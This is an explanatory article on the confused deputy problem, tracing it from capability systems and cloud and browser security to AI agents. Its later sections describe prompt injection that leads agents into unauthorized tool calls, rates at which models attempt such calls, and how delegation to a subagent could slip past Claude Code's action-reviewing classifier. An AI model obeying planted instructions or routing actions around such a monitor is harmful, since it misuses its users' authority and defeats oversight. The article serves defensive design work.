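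To find actual vulnerabilities, the researchers wrote a tool that traced paths through the code of the at-risk system apps, from public components to functions that require a permission. They then built test cases to confirm that the paths worked. They found 15 vulnerabilities in 5 apps. One was in the Settings app, where the component that turned WiFi, Bluetooth and GPS tracking on and off was meant to receive messages from the app's own buttons but accepted them from any app. The true total is probably higher, since the tool couldn't follow some kinds of path and Android's documentation of permissions was incomplete. The researchers notified the Android team, which confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

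Their proposed defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions when it receives a message from another app. (IPC stands for inter-process communication.) If P(D) is the set of permissions of the receiving app, the deputy, and P(R) is that of the requester, then after the message the deputy has only

P(D) ∩ P(R),

the permissions that both apps have. Suppose the deputy may use the camera, the location and text messages, and the requester may use the location and the internet. While handling the request, the deputy can use only the location. If the requester was itself acting for a third app, its permissions have already shrunk, so the limit applies along the whole chain. The system can start a separate copy of the deputy for each request, which leaves the copy that the user is working with unaffected.

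In tests, IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had found. The researchers did not try to stop malicious deputies, which could abuse their permissions directly, or to prevent an app from sharing sensitive data it had obtained legitimately.

The defence also interferes with legitimate cooperation between apps. An app called Beer Cloud used a separate barcode scanner app to identify beers. Beer Cloud didn't have camera permission, so under IPC Inspection the scanner would lose camera access whenever Beer Cloud called it. Beer Cloud would have to request a permission it never used directly, which would give one more app access to the camera. The researchers suggest asking the user for temporary approval instead, but they didn't build or test that feature. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 deliberately offered services to other apps or used such services, and might have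 needed small changes.

Felt and colleagues specify that the lower limit applies when the limits are amounts of money. The shop's assistant would therefore have a $100 limit when it worked for a clerk and a higher one when it worked for a manager, which is what the shop wants. A plain intersection of rights would work less well for Tymshare's compiler. It would protect the billing file, but the compiler could no longer record statistics for users who had no right to write in SYSX.

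David C recommends much the same idea for language models. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges would drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. It could not act on a stranger's legitimate request if that required such a tool, which is a version of Beer Cloud's problem.

### Browsers and cloud accounts

A web browser can be a confused deputy too. When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in their browser. Browsers traditionally attached that cookie to every later request to the site, whichever page caused the request. The standards body W3C describes this as ambient authority. In cross-site request forgery, another website causes the browser to send a request that the first site accepts as the user's own. According to MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*,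 one standard remedy is for the site to put a token in its forms and check it when a form is submitted. Another is to check a header, set by the browser, that shows whether the request came from the same site. Willison (2026) describes replacing tokens with this header in Datasette, a tool for publishing data.

In cloud computing, the deputy can be a company that works for many customers. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a firm that monitors customers' cloud spending. Each customer creates a role, which is a set of rights in their account that the firm may use, and gives the firm the role's identifier. These identifiers aren't secret, so one customer could submit another's, and the firm would then use its legitimate access to the second customer's account on behalf of the first. The standard remedy is an external ID, a unique value that the firm assigns to each customer and includes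 whenever it uses a role for that customer. Each customer sets their role to accept only their own ID. Both the firm and the customer must do this correctly. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* quotes a review by the security firm Praetorian, now several years old, in which 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly. AWS advises vendors to test whether they can use a customer's role without the correct ID and, if they can, not to store the role's identifier until the customer has fixed the problem.

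## What capability systems can and cannot prevent

Most of the remedies described so far give a check more information, such as the clerk's name or a customer's external ID. Hardy preferred capabilities, which combine a reference to an object with the right to use it. Capabilities would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but Rajani and colleagues proved in 2016 that capabilities can't prevent every confused-deputy attack.

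### Names that carry no rights

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares ambient authority, which let the compiler overwrite the billing file, to a world where doors have no keys and open for the right people. On Unix, for example, a program opens a file by giving its name, and the operating system checks only whether the account running the program may use that file. Many such systems rely on access lists, which record who may use each file.

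The standard Unix programs cp and cat can both copy a file. The cp program receives both file names as text, and since a user might type any name, it needs access to every file the user can read or write. With cat, the user's shell can open both files first and pass cat a file descriptor for each, which is a reference that only that running copy of cat can use. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that cat could do this job with no other access, although on an ordinary system it still runs with all the user's rights.

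A capability works much like that file descriptor. In an object-capability system, programs can affect each other only by sending messages through capabilities. A program may start with a capability, get one by creating a new object, or receive one in a message. To pass on a capability, the sender must have both that capability and one for the recipient. Two groups of programs with no capabilities connecting them can therefore never become connected.

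### The compiler with capabilities

Hardy describes how the compiler would work under this rule:

1. The staff install the compiler with a capability for the statistics file. It gets no license to write to anything else in SYSX.
2. A user who wants debugging output runs the compiler and passes it a capability for the file that should receive the output.
3. The compiler writes the debugging output with the user's capability.
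4. The compiler writes the statistics with its own capability.

The user has no capability for the billing file, so they can't send the output there. The user can still type the file's name, but the name is only text, and the compiler can't turn it into access.

Capabilities remove the problem with the earlier fixes, which required the compiler to judge file names. Someone with legitimate access to SYSX can pass a capability for a file there, and the compiler will use it like any other. The statistics file is also protected from users who have no capability for it. The two writes that looked identical to the operating system now use different capabilities. Users still influence the statistics, because their programs determine which language features the compiler counts. This influence is harmless here, but capabilities would not prevent it.

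Hardy feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. He reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he worked for the company that developed KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He warns that for some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

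In the shop, each clerk could have a capability for a refund service that rejects anything over $100, and managers could have one without that limit. The assistant would have no refund capability of its own. If a clerk asked it for a $900 refund, it could use only the clerk's capability, and the refund would fail.

This would work without the assistant knowing the clerk's limit, which Karp considers important. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Miller (2026) started, Karp objects to having deputies check their requesters' permissions, because in many situations a deputy's knowledge of those permissions can violate policy or even the law. His example is HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

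### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes everything it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a computer's password file and Bob doesn't. But Alice is allowed to send Bob messages, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob then has the authority to read the file without having permission.

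Bob's authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to send him messages, and her behaviour. If Alice stops sending copies, Bob loses his authority, although nobody's permissions have changed. Similarly, a clerk in the shop has permission to refund $100 but authority to refund any amount, because the assistant will issue larger refunds on request.

An auditor who listed every account's permissions would find that clerks may refund up to $100 and the assistant may refund any amount, as the shop intended. The list wouldn't show that the assistant acts on clerks' requests.

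Miller and Shapiro show that good security practice can also hide an indirect route from review. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to a program called Carol and be able to withdraw it later. She creates a forwarder that passes Bob's messages to Carol, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps the means to switch it off. If someone later compromises Carol, a security officer may list what has permission to access it directly. The list will include Alice and the forwarder but omit Bob, even if he used Carol every day, because his capability is for the forwarder.

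There are two ways to estimate authority more reliably. The cautious way is to ignore behaviour and assume that every program might do anything its permissions allow. If no chain of permissions connects Bob to the password file, he can't read it, but if there is a chain, he might be able to. The other way also considers what particular programs do. For example, Alice can examine the forwarder's few lines of code and conclude that it will never give Bob a direct capability for Carol.

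It is much harder to predict what a language model will do with text that nobody has seen yet. It is therefore usually sensible to make the cautious assumption that anyone who can get text to the shop's assistant may be able to make it do anything it has permission to do.

The distinction also affects how to read Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. Miller and Shapiro write that it is unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. If the shop removed its clerks' refund permission entirely, the clerks could still get a refund of any size through the assistant.

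### The argument against access lists

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities are much better than access lists at avoiding confused deputies. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A deputy has rights from more than one source. To use them safely, it must use each right only for its intended purpose.
2. If a program can't identify which right it is using, it can't connect that right to a purpose.
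3. Under ambient authority, programs don't select the rights they use. Access-list systems work this way in practice.
4. Access lists also separate names from rights. The system stores the list with the file, and the list refers to users. Users need some other way to refer to the file, and the name they use carries no right. One party can therefore supply the name while another supplies the right.
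5. An object capability combines the name and the right. Any request that refers to an object this way includes the right to use it, so whoever makes the request has selected that right.
6. A malicious party therefore can't direct a deputy to an object that the party has no right to use.

The third step describes how access-list systems usually work, but they could work differently. Tymshare's extra system call let the compiler choose between its own rights and the user's without using capabilities. Rajani and colleagues see no theoretical reason why an access-list system couldn't require programs to select their rights. The fourth step is harder to avoid. Miller and colleagues consider it impossible for an access-list system to combine names and rights, because the lists point from files to users rather than from users to files.

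The sixth step covers only attacks in which someone directs the deputy to the wrong object. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. A deputy with several capabilities might try each until one works, as the shop's assistant would if it kept a manager's capability from an earlier conversation and used it after a clerk's capability failed. In their comparison of systems, they rate access lists "danger" and object capabilities "best", which is weaker than calling object capabilities immune. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the susceptibility of access lists to confused deputies a fatal flaw that capability systems lack.

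The 2026 thread shows that the claimed advantage of capability systems depends on what counts as one. Jonathan Shapiro, a co-author of both 2003 papers, wrote that a deputy has no way to connect the permissions it intends to use with a particular resource. Karp replied that some certificate systems make that connection. Miller answered that Shapiro meant systems without capabilities, and that Karp's examples were capability systems or close to them. That classification is reasonable, but if every system that lets a deputy make the connection counts as a capability system, the claim that other systems can't do so is true by definition.

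### Two ways to control writing

Rajani and colleagues test the claim in a small programming language. Each item in memory has an owner, and the principals have ranks. Code running for a principal P may write to an item r only if

P ≥ owner(r),

which means that P ranks at least as high as the item's owner. The paper gives the language two semantics, or sets of rules for running programs, which enforce this policy at different moments.

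Under the access control semantics, a program may obtain any reference, and the check happens when it tries to write. Under the capability semantics, the check happens whenever the program computes a value. If the value is a reference for writing to an item, and the code's principal doesn't rank high enough to write to that item, the program stops. Both semantics prevent code from writing directly to an item that its principal may not write to.

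The first theorem is that the access control semantics allows every step that the capability semantics allows, and some that it forbids. For example, suppose that a program may write to item a but not to item b, and that it stores a reference to b inside a. Access control allows this because the program writes only to a. The capability semantics stops the program as soon as it computes the reference to b. This would be like forbidding a clerk to forward a link to a document that only managers may edit, even though the link doesn't let the clerk edit it.

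The access control semantics is more permissive, which isn't necessarily an advantage, since it also lets the confused compiler overwrite the billing file. The capability semantics is also stricter than many real capability systems, in which a program may use any reference it obtains. Rajani and colleagues add an explicit policy because otherwise a bug that leaked a reference would count as a legitimate grant. They acknowledge that checking every value adds a lot of overhead, and they present the semantics as an ideal model.

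### Attacks that capabilities don't stop

An attacker can influence a deputy by explicit or implicit designation. In explicit designation, the attacker supplies the reference to the target, as Tymshare's user did by naming the billing file. The capability semantics prevents this, because the attacker can't compute a reference to an item it isn't allowed to write to. In implicit designation, the deputy already has the reference, and the attacker influences what the deputy writes there.

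To prove that capabilities don't stop every attack, Rajani and colleagues need only one program that remains vulnerable. Suppose the attacker may write to item s but not to item p, and the deputy may write to both. The deputy's whole program is

p := s,

which copies the contents of s into p. Suppose also that p doesn't contain 42 at the start.

If the attacker writes 42 to s, the deputy copies it to p. If the attacker writes 41 instead, p ends up containing 41. The attacker therefore affects the final value of p, but couldn't have written 42 there directly. Meeting either condition in the 2016 definition would have made the program safe, but it meets neither, so it is open to a confused-deputy attack.

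The capability semantics nevertheless lets the program finish. The attacker used only a reference to s, which the attacker is allowed to write to. The reference to p was in the deputy's own code, and the deputy was allowed to use it. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection through a web server that has access to a protected database.

An attacker can affect the protected item without supplying the data written to it. In another example, the deputy writes 41 or 42 to p, depending on a yes-or-no value the attacker controls. A refund form could work the same way if ticking a "damaged on arrival" box were enough to make the assistant pay.

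Under Karp's narrower definition, in which someone else designates the resource, neither program is a confused deputy because the deputy's own code chose p. This definition makes the 2003 and 2016 papers easier to reconcile. In both, capabilities stop an attacker from directing a deputy to a forbidden object, and the papers differ mainly on whether the term "confused deputy" should also cover attacks on what the deputy writes. The narrower definition doesn't make those attacks less harmful to a payment record.

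### What it would take to stop them

Rajani and colleagues prove that the capability semantics is sufficient to prevent confused deputy attacks under two restrictions. The deputy's code must not contain references for writing to the protected items that the attacker wants to alter, and neither must the computer's memory when the program starts. A deputy could get such a reference only from its code, from memory or from the attacker. The restrictions rule out the code and memory, and the capability semantics rules out the attacker, so no deputy can write to the protected items.

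These restrictions conflict with the purpose of a deputy, which is to do things its users can't. Under them, the compiler could have a capability for the statistics file only in an endorsed section of code that the guarantee doesn't cover. The restrictions also exclude harmless programs, such as one that writes 1 to p whatever the attacker does. Rajani and colleagues say the restricted language is useless for almost all practical purposes.

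Provenance tracking needs fewer restrictions because it follows the attacker's influence. It labels each value with the lowest rank among the owners of the data that the program read to compute it. When a deputy writes to an item, the system compares the item's owner with the labels on the value and the reference. If either label ranks too low, the write fails. In the copying program, the value 42 comes from s, which the attacker may write to, so its label ranks too low for a write to p. A fixed number in the deputy's code gets the highest label.

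The simpler of the paper's two versions tracks values as the program reads and copies them but ignores their effect on which instructions run next. Its proof still requires that the deputy's code contain no references to the protected items, but memory that the attacker can write to may contain them, because anything read from there has a low label. The full version also tracks the conditions that determine which instructions run. It prevents every attack that meets the 2016 definition without restricting the programs or the memory, although endorsed code remains exempt.

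Full tracking adds more runtime overhead and stops more harmless programs. The table compares how the four semantics handle five of the paper's examples.

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Simple provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: the attacker chooses the file that the compiler overwrites | Runs | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attack: the deputy copies the attacker's value into a protected item | Runs | Runs | Stopped | Stopped |
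| Attack: the attacker's setting determines which value the deputy writes | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stopped |
| Harmless: a program copies lower-ranked data into a higher-ranked item | Runs | Runs | Stopped | Stopped |
| Harmless: lower-ranked data determines which value a program writes | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stopped |

The harmless programs do almost the same things as the attacks. They count as harmless because no attacker takes part, but the labels record only that lower-ranked data influenced the result, so full provenance tracking blocks these programs unless someone endorses them.

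### When the influence is text

A coding agent's model refers to files and commands by name, and the harness acts on those names with the user's privileges. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, identify this as a confused deputy problem. Their system, CapScope, stores each agent's permissions outside the model's context and checks every tool call against them. They call these permissions capabilities but acknowledge that CapScope isn't an object-capability system, because the model still refers to things by name and the harness looks up whether each call is allowed.

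CapScope limits the agent's permissions before the agent reads anything that might contain an injection. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit, and each subagent gets only some of the permissions within it.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, planting instructions for an unwanted action in material the agents would read. They ran each of four configurations 75 times. The unwanted action took effect in 47 runs with ambient authority, 33 with a policy written for the task but shared by all the agents, and 3 with CapScope. CapScope completed 68 repairs and averaged 316 seconds per run, compared with 72 repairs and 145 seconds under ambient authority. The test used only one model, and larger jobs might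 need permissions that are harder to predict.

Even with CapScope, the planted text led the model to propose the unwanted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but in most cases the agent lacked the permission to carry it out. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining failures to permissions broader than the subtask needed, or to planted text that affected which permissions a subagent received.

None of the unwanted actions was necessary for the repairs, so a narrow set of permissions could exclude them all. If an injection led an agent to make a harmful change to the file it was supposed to fix, that change would be much harder to exclude. Bouras and colleagues accept that CapScope can't prevent the misuse of permissions it has deliberately granted.

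That is the problem of implicit designation again, except that the value the attacker supplies is text. Suppose the shop's assistant has a capability for refunding up to $100 on one order, and a customer's message persuades it to refund goods that weren't faulty. The customer supplied no reference, and the assistant used a right it was supposed to have. The capability limits the loss to $100, but it doesn't record what led the assistant to use it.

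## The difference between access to a tool and permission for a call

The shop's assistant has a refund tool because refunds are part of its job. Choosing which tools an agent can call is known as tool exposure. Whether the assistant may refund this customer $900 on this clerk's behalf is decided by per-call authorization, which checks each call, with its actual arguments, before it runs. Some papers call tool exposure "capability gating", a term unrelated to Hardy's capabilities.

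Many runtimes also check each call against the tool's schema, which describes the arguments and their types. The schema for the refund tool might require the order number to be text and the amount to be a number. This check would reject a call with the word "everything" in the amount field, but it would accept both 50 and 900. It would also accept any correctly written account number, no matter who owns the account. Authorization depends on facts that aren't in the schema, such as the clerk's limit or which accounts the shop has verified.

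### The Instagram password resets

A missing check on one value let strangers take over Instagram accounts in 2026. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their accounts. Users could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. Because of a bug, the system didn't properly verify that the address matched the one on the account, so it sent links to unrelated addresses. Whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

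The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list Meta's total of 20,225 people affected and date the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the account owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same caveat to the total.

The support tool was allowed to request reset links, and the addresses could receive email. But the addresses did not match the accounts, which only a check of both values together could catch. Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended and blames "a separate code path". Nothing in Meta's explanation suggests that anyone deceived the model, so a model that was harder to deceive might not have helped. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the outstanding links. It also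 promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, so that the system compares the address with the account's records before any reset begins.

### An audit of three agent toolkits

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph; LlamaIndex, another library for building agents; and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit used fixed, published versions, so anyone can examine the same code.

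The audit looked at whether each toolkit's code checks the concrete argument values of a model's proposed call against a policy before the call takes effect, and refuses the call if the check fails. A check counted only if it was on by default and deterministic.

| Toolkit | What it limits by default | What it does with argument values by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | Which tools the agent can call | Usually checks their form, then runs the tool |
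| LlamaIndex | Which tools the agent can call | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Which actions the agent can take, within the rights of its API key | Forwards the amount, customer and other payment details |

All three limit which tools or actions are available, but none checks concrete values against a policy by default. Developers who want human approval in LangChain or LlamaIndex have to set it up themselves.

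Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the finding for LangChain using a simulated payment system and a scripted model output that proposed changing a merchant's payout account to an unverified one. LangChain's normal code made the change, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. The finding about Stripe comes from reading the code, and the audit didn't cover Stripe's hosted server, which may have further checks. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and doesn't claim that any of the products is vulnerable.

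None of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined imports a general-purpose framework, so the audit doesn't directly apply to them.

### How ScopeGate decides on a payment

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It decides on each proposed call without using a language model, by comparing the call with a policy that the operator writes and keeps outside the model's reach.

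Suppose the shop lets its assistant pay suppliers up to $500, and only into accounts that the shop has verified. The assistant proposes to pay a courier $300 into its verified account. ScopeGate handles the call in five stages:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. It lists the supplier payment tool, so the call continues.
2. Allowed values: if the policy restricts an argument, the value must be on its list. The courier's account is.
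3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit, as 300 is.
4. Protection against repeats: the runtime must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that a payment service can use to recognise a retry and avoid paying twice. It does.
5. Default denial: ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed every stage, and it treats an error as a refusal. This call has passed, so the courier gets paid.

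Suppose the assistant reads an email saying that the courier has changed banks, and proposes to pay the $300 into the new account. The tool, amount and key are all acceptable, and the account number is well formed. But the account isn't on the shop's list, so ScopeGate refuses the payment at the second stage.

ScopeGate would also refuse the payment if the courier really had changed banks, until someone at the shop verified the new account and updated the policy. It can only return "allow" or "deny", so it can't pass a doubtful payment to a manager.

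It also wouldn't fully solve the shop's refund problem. ScopeGate's published algorithm uses the tool, its arguments and the idempotency key, but not the user's identity. Its review is therefore action-keyed, and a $100 ceiling on refunds would apply to managers as well as clerks. The shop could load a different policy for each group, but then the runtime would have to reliably identify who was using the assistant.

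Testing exposed a flaw in an early version of ScopeGate's money ceiling. It refused amounts above the limit but let through the special value "not a number", which does not count as greater than any limit. The current version accepts only amounts within the allowed range, which excludes that value.

A fixed list of accounts suits a shop with a few regular suppliers better than one that pays new people every day. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which a separate model call sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and plans where each sensitive value may come from. The plan could require the account number to come from a lookup in the supplier database. Ordinary code then checks the actual value just before the payment. Mellafe Zuvic would not accept this design, because no part of a ScopeGate policy may come from a model, in case injected text corrupts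 the policy as well as the call. That danger is smaller when the planning model never sees outside text, though the model can still misunderstand the request.

### What the test results show

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 unauthorized calls, and it refused them all. In a second test, a language model tried 40 times to get a call through and received ScopeGate's reasons for refusing. Twenty-nine of the tries were unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Nine others were malformed, and the other two were harmless calls that it allowed. In a separate test of 10 harmless calls, ScopeGate allowed them all.

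Samples this small leave a lot of room for error. If a test produces no failures in n independent random trials, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The limit, p, is about 26% for 10 trials and about 10% for 29. So ScopeGate might still refuse a quarter of a shop's ordinary payments, even if the ten harmless calls were a random sample of them.

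The trials weren't random samples, so even these limits are only a rough guide. The second model could adjust after each refusal, so its attempts weren't independent. ScopeGate's developer wrote the 48 fixed calls, and ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same conditions. The result shows that it handles those 48 correctly, but not how it would handle calls its developer didn't think of. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that the zeros apply only to these tests.

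*Before the Tool Call* reports a larger test of another per-call check, the Open Agent Passport. The paper's author works for the company that developed the Passport. Participants competed for a $5,000 bounty by trying to talk an agent into unauthorized actions. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. A comparable group facing a restrictive policy succeeded in none of 879 attempts, which would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3% if the attempts were independent.

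This is much stronger evidence that the check runs reliably and that talking to the model doesn't switch it off. But a policy that forbids an action should stop it every time, however persuasive the request. It is harder to establish whether a shop's policy forbids the right things and still lets the staff do their work. The paper excludes authorized actions with unintended side effects from what the system defends against, and it assumes that the runtime calls the check before each tool. The reference version doesn't implement the "escalate" result yet.

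A missing rule is a problem even for a checker that works perfectly. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorization system with machine-checked proofs for its core functions, but acknowledges that its monitor can't enforce a requirement that nobody put in the policy. If the shop forgot to restrict the destination of supplier payments, such a system would apply the policy correctly and still allow a payment to the wrong account.

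### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

A per-call check is more valuable if models often propose calls that it should refuse. Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models in a simulation with instructions planted in the material they read. The 12 cheaper models, the kind companies might choose for high-volume work, had a mean attempt rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

A trial counted as an attempt if the model issued an unauthorized tool call or produced a test marker that served as equivalent evidence. The environment blocked any real effect, so the rate of 0.603 measures how often the model made an attempt, not how often such attacks would succeed against a deployed agent. ScopeGate would refuse the calls its policy forbids, but a runtime that checked only the tool's name and argument types would execute them if they were well formed.

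The means don't show how much individual models differed. GPT-4o mini made an attempt in every trial, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro made none, and both groups included models with unusually high rates. The comparison has no confidence interval, and Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by cost and apparent suitability, not by which ones companies use. The comparison still gives a shop some reason to prefer a flagship model, but not to rely on one in place of a check.

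### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they released the current specification in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol overview calls the application that contains the model a host. Clients inside the host connect to servers, which offer the tools. A client requests a server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and schema. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

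The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page allows a server to show each caller only the tools that their authorization covers, so the shop's server could hide the refund tool from clerks. When a tool is called, the server must validate the inputs and "implement proper access controls", but the page doesn't define what those controls should check. It is more specific about identifiers such as a shopping basket's number. If a server authenticates its callers, it should treat such an identifier as "a name, not a capability" and check the caller's right to use it on every call.

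The July release also requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway (a program that all requests pass through) can authorize them without reading the rest. A gateway that reads only the name can't distinguish a $50 refund from a $900 refund. A tool's developer can also have selected arguments, such as the amount, copied into headers so that the gateway can tell the two apart.

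The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow the specification's OAuth-based rules. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from their environment. Those credentials are ambient authority unless the server adds its own checks.

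The specification is much stricter about passing tokens on. A client must request a token for a particular server, and the server must reject any token meant for another. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token and may not forward the client's. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a service that receives a forwarded token may accept it as if the server had already checked it, and may log the wrong source for the request. A separate token avoids this, but if it identifies only the assistant, the payment service still can't determine which clerk asked for the refund.

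The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) page also has a confused deputy rule for servers that connect clients to another company's service using one fixed identity for all of them. Once a user has approved that identity, the other company might not ask again, even if the next request comes from a client the user has never approved. The server must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding its request. The external IDs that AWS recommends similarly distinguish between customers who share one deputy.

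Consent to connect a client to a service doesn't settle which payments the client may later make. For individual calls, the specification mainly makes recommendations. A person should always be able to deny a tool call, and clients should show users the arguments and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. The overview sounds stricter, stating that "hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it defines "must" as a formal requirement only in capital letters, and here the word is in lower case. It also states that the protocol itself can't enforce these principles.

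A server can still use the protocol to make permission depend on an argument. If a token's scopes are too narrow for a call, the server can refuse it and specify the scopes the call needs, which the server may work out from the arguments. The client can then request a broader token. The shop's server could require an extra scope for refunds over $100, and the system that issues the tokens could grant that scope only to managers. This would stop the clerk's $900 refund, provided the request came with the clerk's own token.

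### Whether authorization is the integrator's job

A framework's developers can reasonably argue that authorization is the job of the integrator, the developer who uses the framework to build a particular agent. LangChain can't know the shop's refund limit or its couriers' account numbers. Requiring a policy for every tool would also be a nuisance for someone whose agent only looks up the weather. Integrators can add their own checks, and *Before the Tool Call* lists working integrations with LangChain and several other products. It also cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned their framework's authorization and written their own, which suggests that a built-in system wouldn't suit everyone.

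This is a good argument for letting integrators write the rules, but a weaker one for running calls when there are no rules. A framework can require a policy even if its maintainers don't know the refund limit. It could block any tool that changes something until the integrator supplied a policy or explicitly turned the requirement off. The framework also dispatches calls through a central point, whereas an integrator who adds checks to one tool at a time may forget one.

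Experience with MCP suggests that many integrators don't add the checks. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency published in May, reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely. Those that include it often don't enforce separate permissions for actions such as reading and deleting. Servers that users have approved can often gain new functions without another approval. The guidance doesn't give counts, and it predates the July specification, but authorization remains optional in that version too.

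Requiring a policy wouldn't guarantee a good one, since a developer in a hurry could write a rule that allows everything. The framework would also have to know which tools make changes. MCP servers can describe how their tools behave, but clients must treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A cautious framework could assume that a tool makes changes until the integrator marks it as harmless, which would be a little extra work for the person with the weather agent.

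With that default, an integrator who did nothing would probably notice within the hour that the agent couldn't issue refunds. Under the defaults that Mellafe Zuvic found, the agent works immediately, and the first sign of a missing check may be a payment to the wrong account.

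## Whose authority a subagent carries

A per-call check can apply a clerk's $100 refund limit only if it receives the clerk's identity. That identity is easily lost when the shop's assistant hands the refund to a billing agent, because the billing agent gets its instructions from the assistant, which then appears to be the requester.

### Checks at the handoff in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in a coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews riskier actions before they run. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose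 by itself counts as unauthorized until the user approves it.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. Anthropic considers this request too vague to authorize deleting the copies on a shared server. If the orchestrator tried to delete them itself, the classifier could detect that the user hadn't asked for that. But if the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete them, then in the subagent's conversation, as Anthropic puts it, "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message". A classifier given only that conversation can't distinguish a deletion the user requested from one the orchestrator decided on.

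Claude Code therefore runs the classifier on the handoff as well, while the user's real messages are still available. If the orchestrator's task goes beyond what the user asked for, the classifier can block the delegation.

The classifier also reviews the subagent's full action history when the subagent finishes, because a task that was harmless at the start can go wrong if the subagent reads a planted instruction along the way. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still passes the result to the orchestrator with a security warning added. Discarding the result couldn't undo what the subagent had already done, but it would prevent the orchestrator from acting on the result. With a warning, whether the orchestrator acts on the result depends on how its model responds.

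### Default settings in ServiceNow's Now Assist

In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni described a weakness in the default settings of Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agent platform. According to The Hacker News, the platform put agents in the same team by default and made each one discoverable once published. An agent with a minor job could therefore enlist a more powerful one. If the minor agent read planted text, the powerful agent could change records or send out data. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

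ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it revised its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The recommended settings are:

- Run powerful agents in supervised mode, in which a person approves a tool's action before it runs.
- Turn off the property that allows an autonomous override.
- Divide agents into teams according to their duties.
- Monitor the agents for suspicious behaviour.

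Putting agents on separate teams addresses the default most directly, because an agent that reads outside text then has no powerful agent on its team to call. Supervised mode helps even if the teams are badly divided, but it takes up people's time.

Passing on the user's identity would have stopped the $900 refund, but it isn't enough here. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the user who started the interaction. If a manager asks for a summary of a complaint, all the agents involved may have the manager's rights, even though a stranger wrote the complaint.

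A different configuration can lose the user's identity altogether. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) explains that an agent can run either as a "dynamic user", with the identity of whoever invoked it, or as an "AI user", with its own account and roles. Dynamic user is the default, and AI users are for agents that need more rights than the people who invoke them. Each agent also has an access list of who may invoke it, and the platform checks this list against the identity of the component directly before the agent.

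Suppose a clerk invokes an intake agent, which calls a refund agent that only managers may invoke. The refund agent runs as a dynamic user.

| Intake agent runs as | Identity checked by the refund agent's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic user | Clerk | The platform refuses the call |
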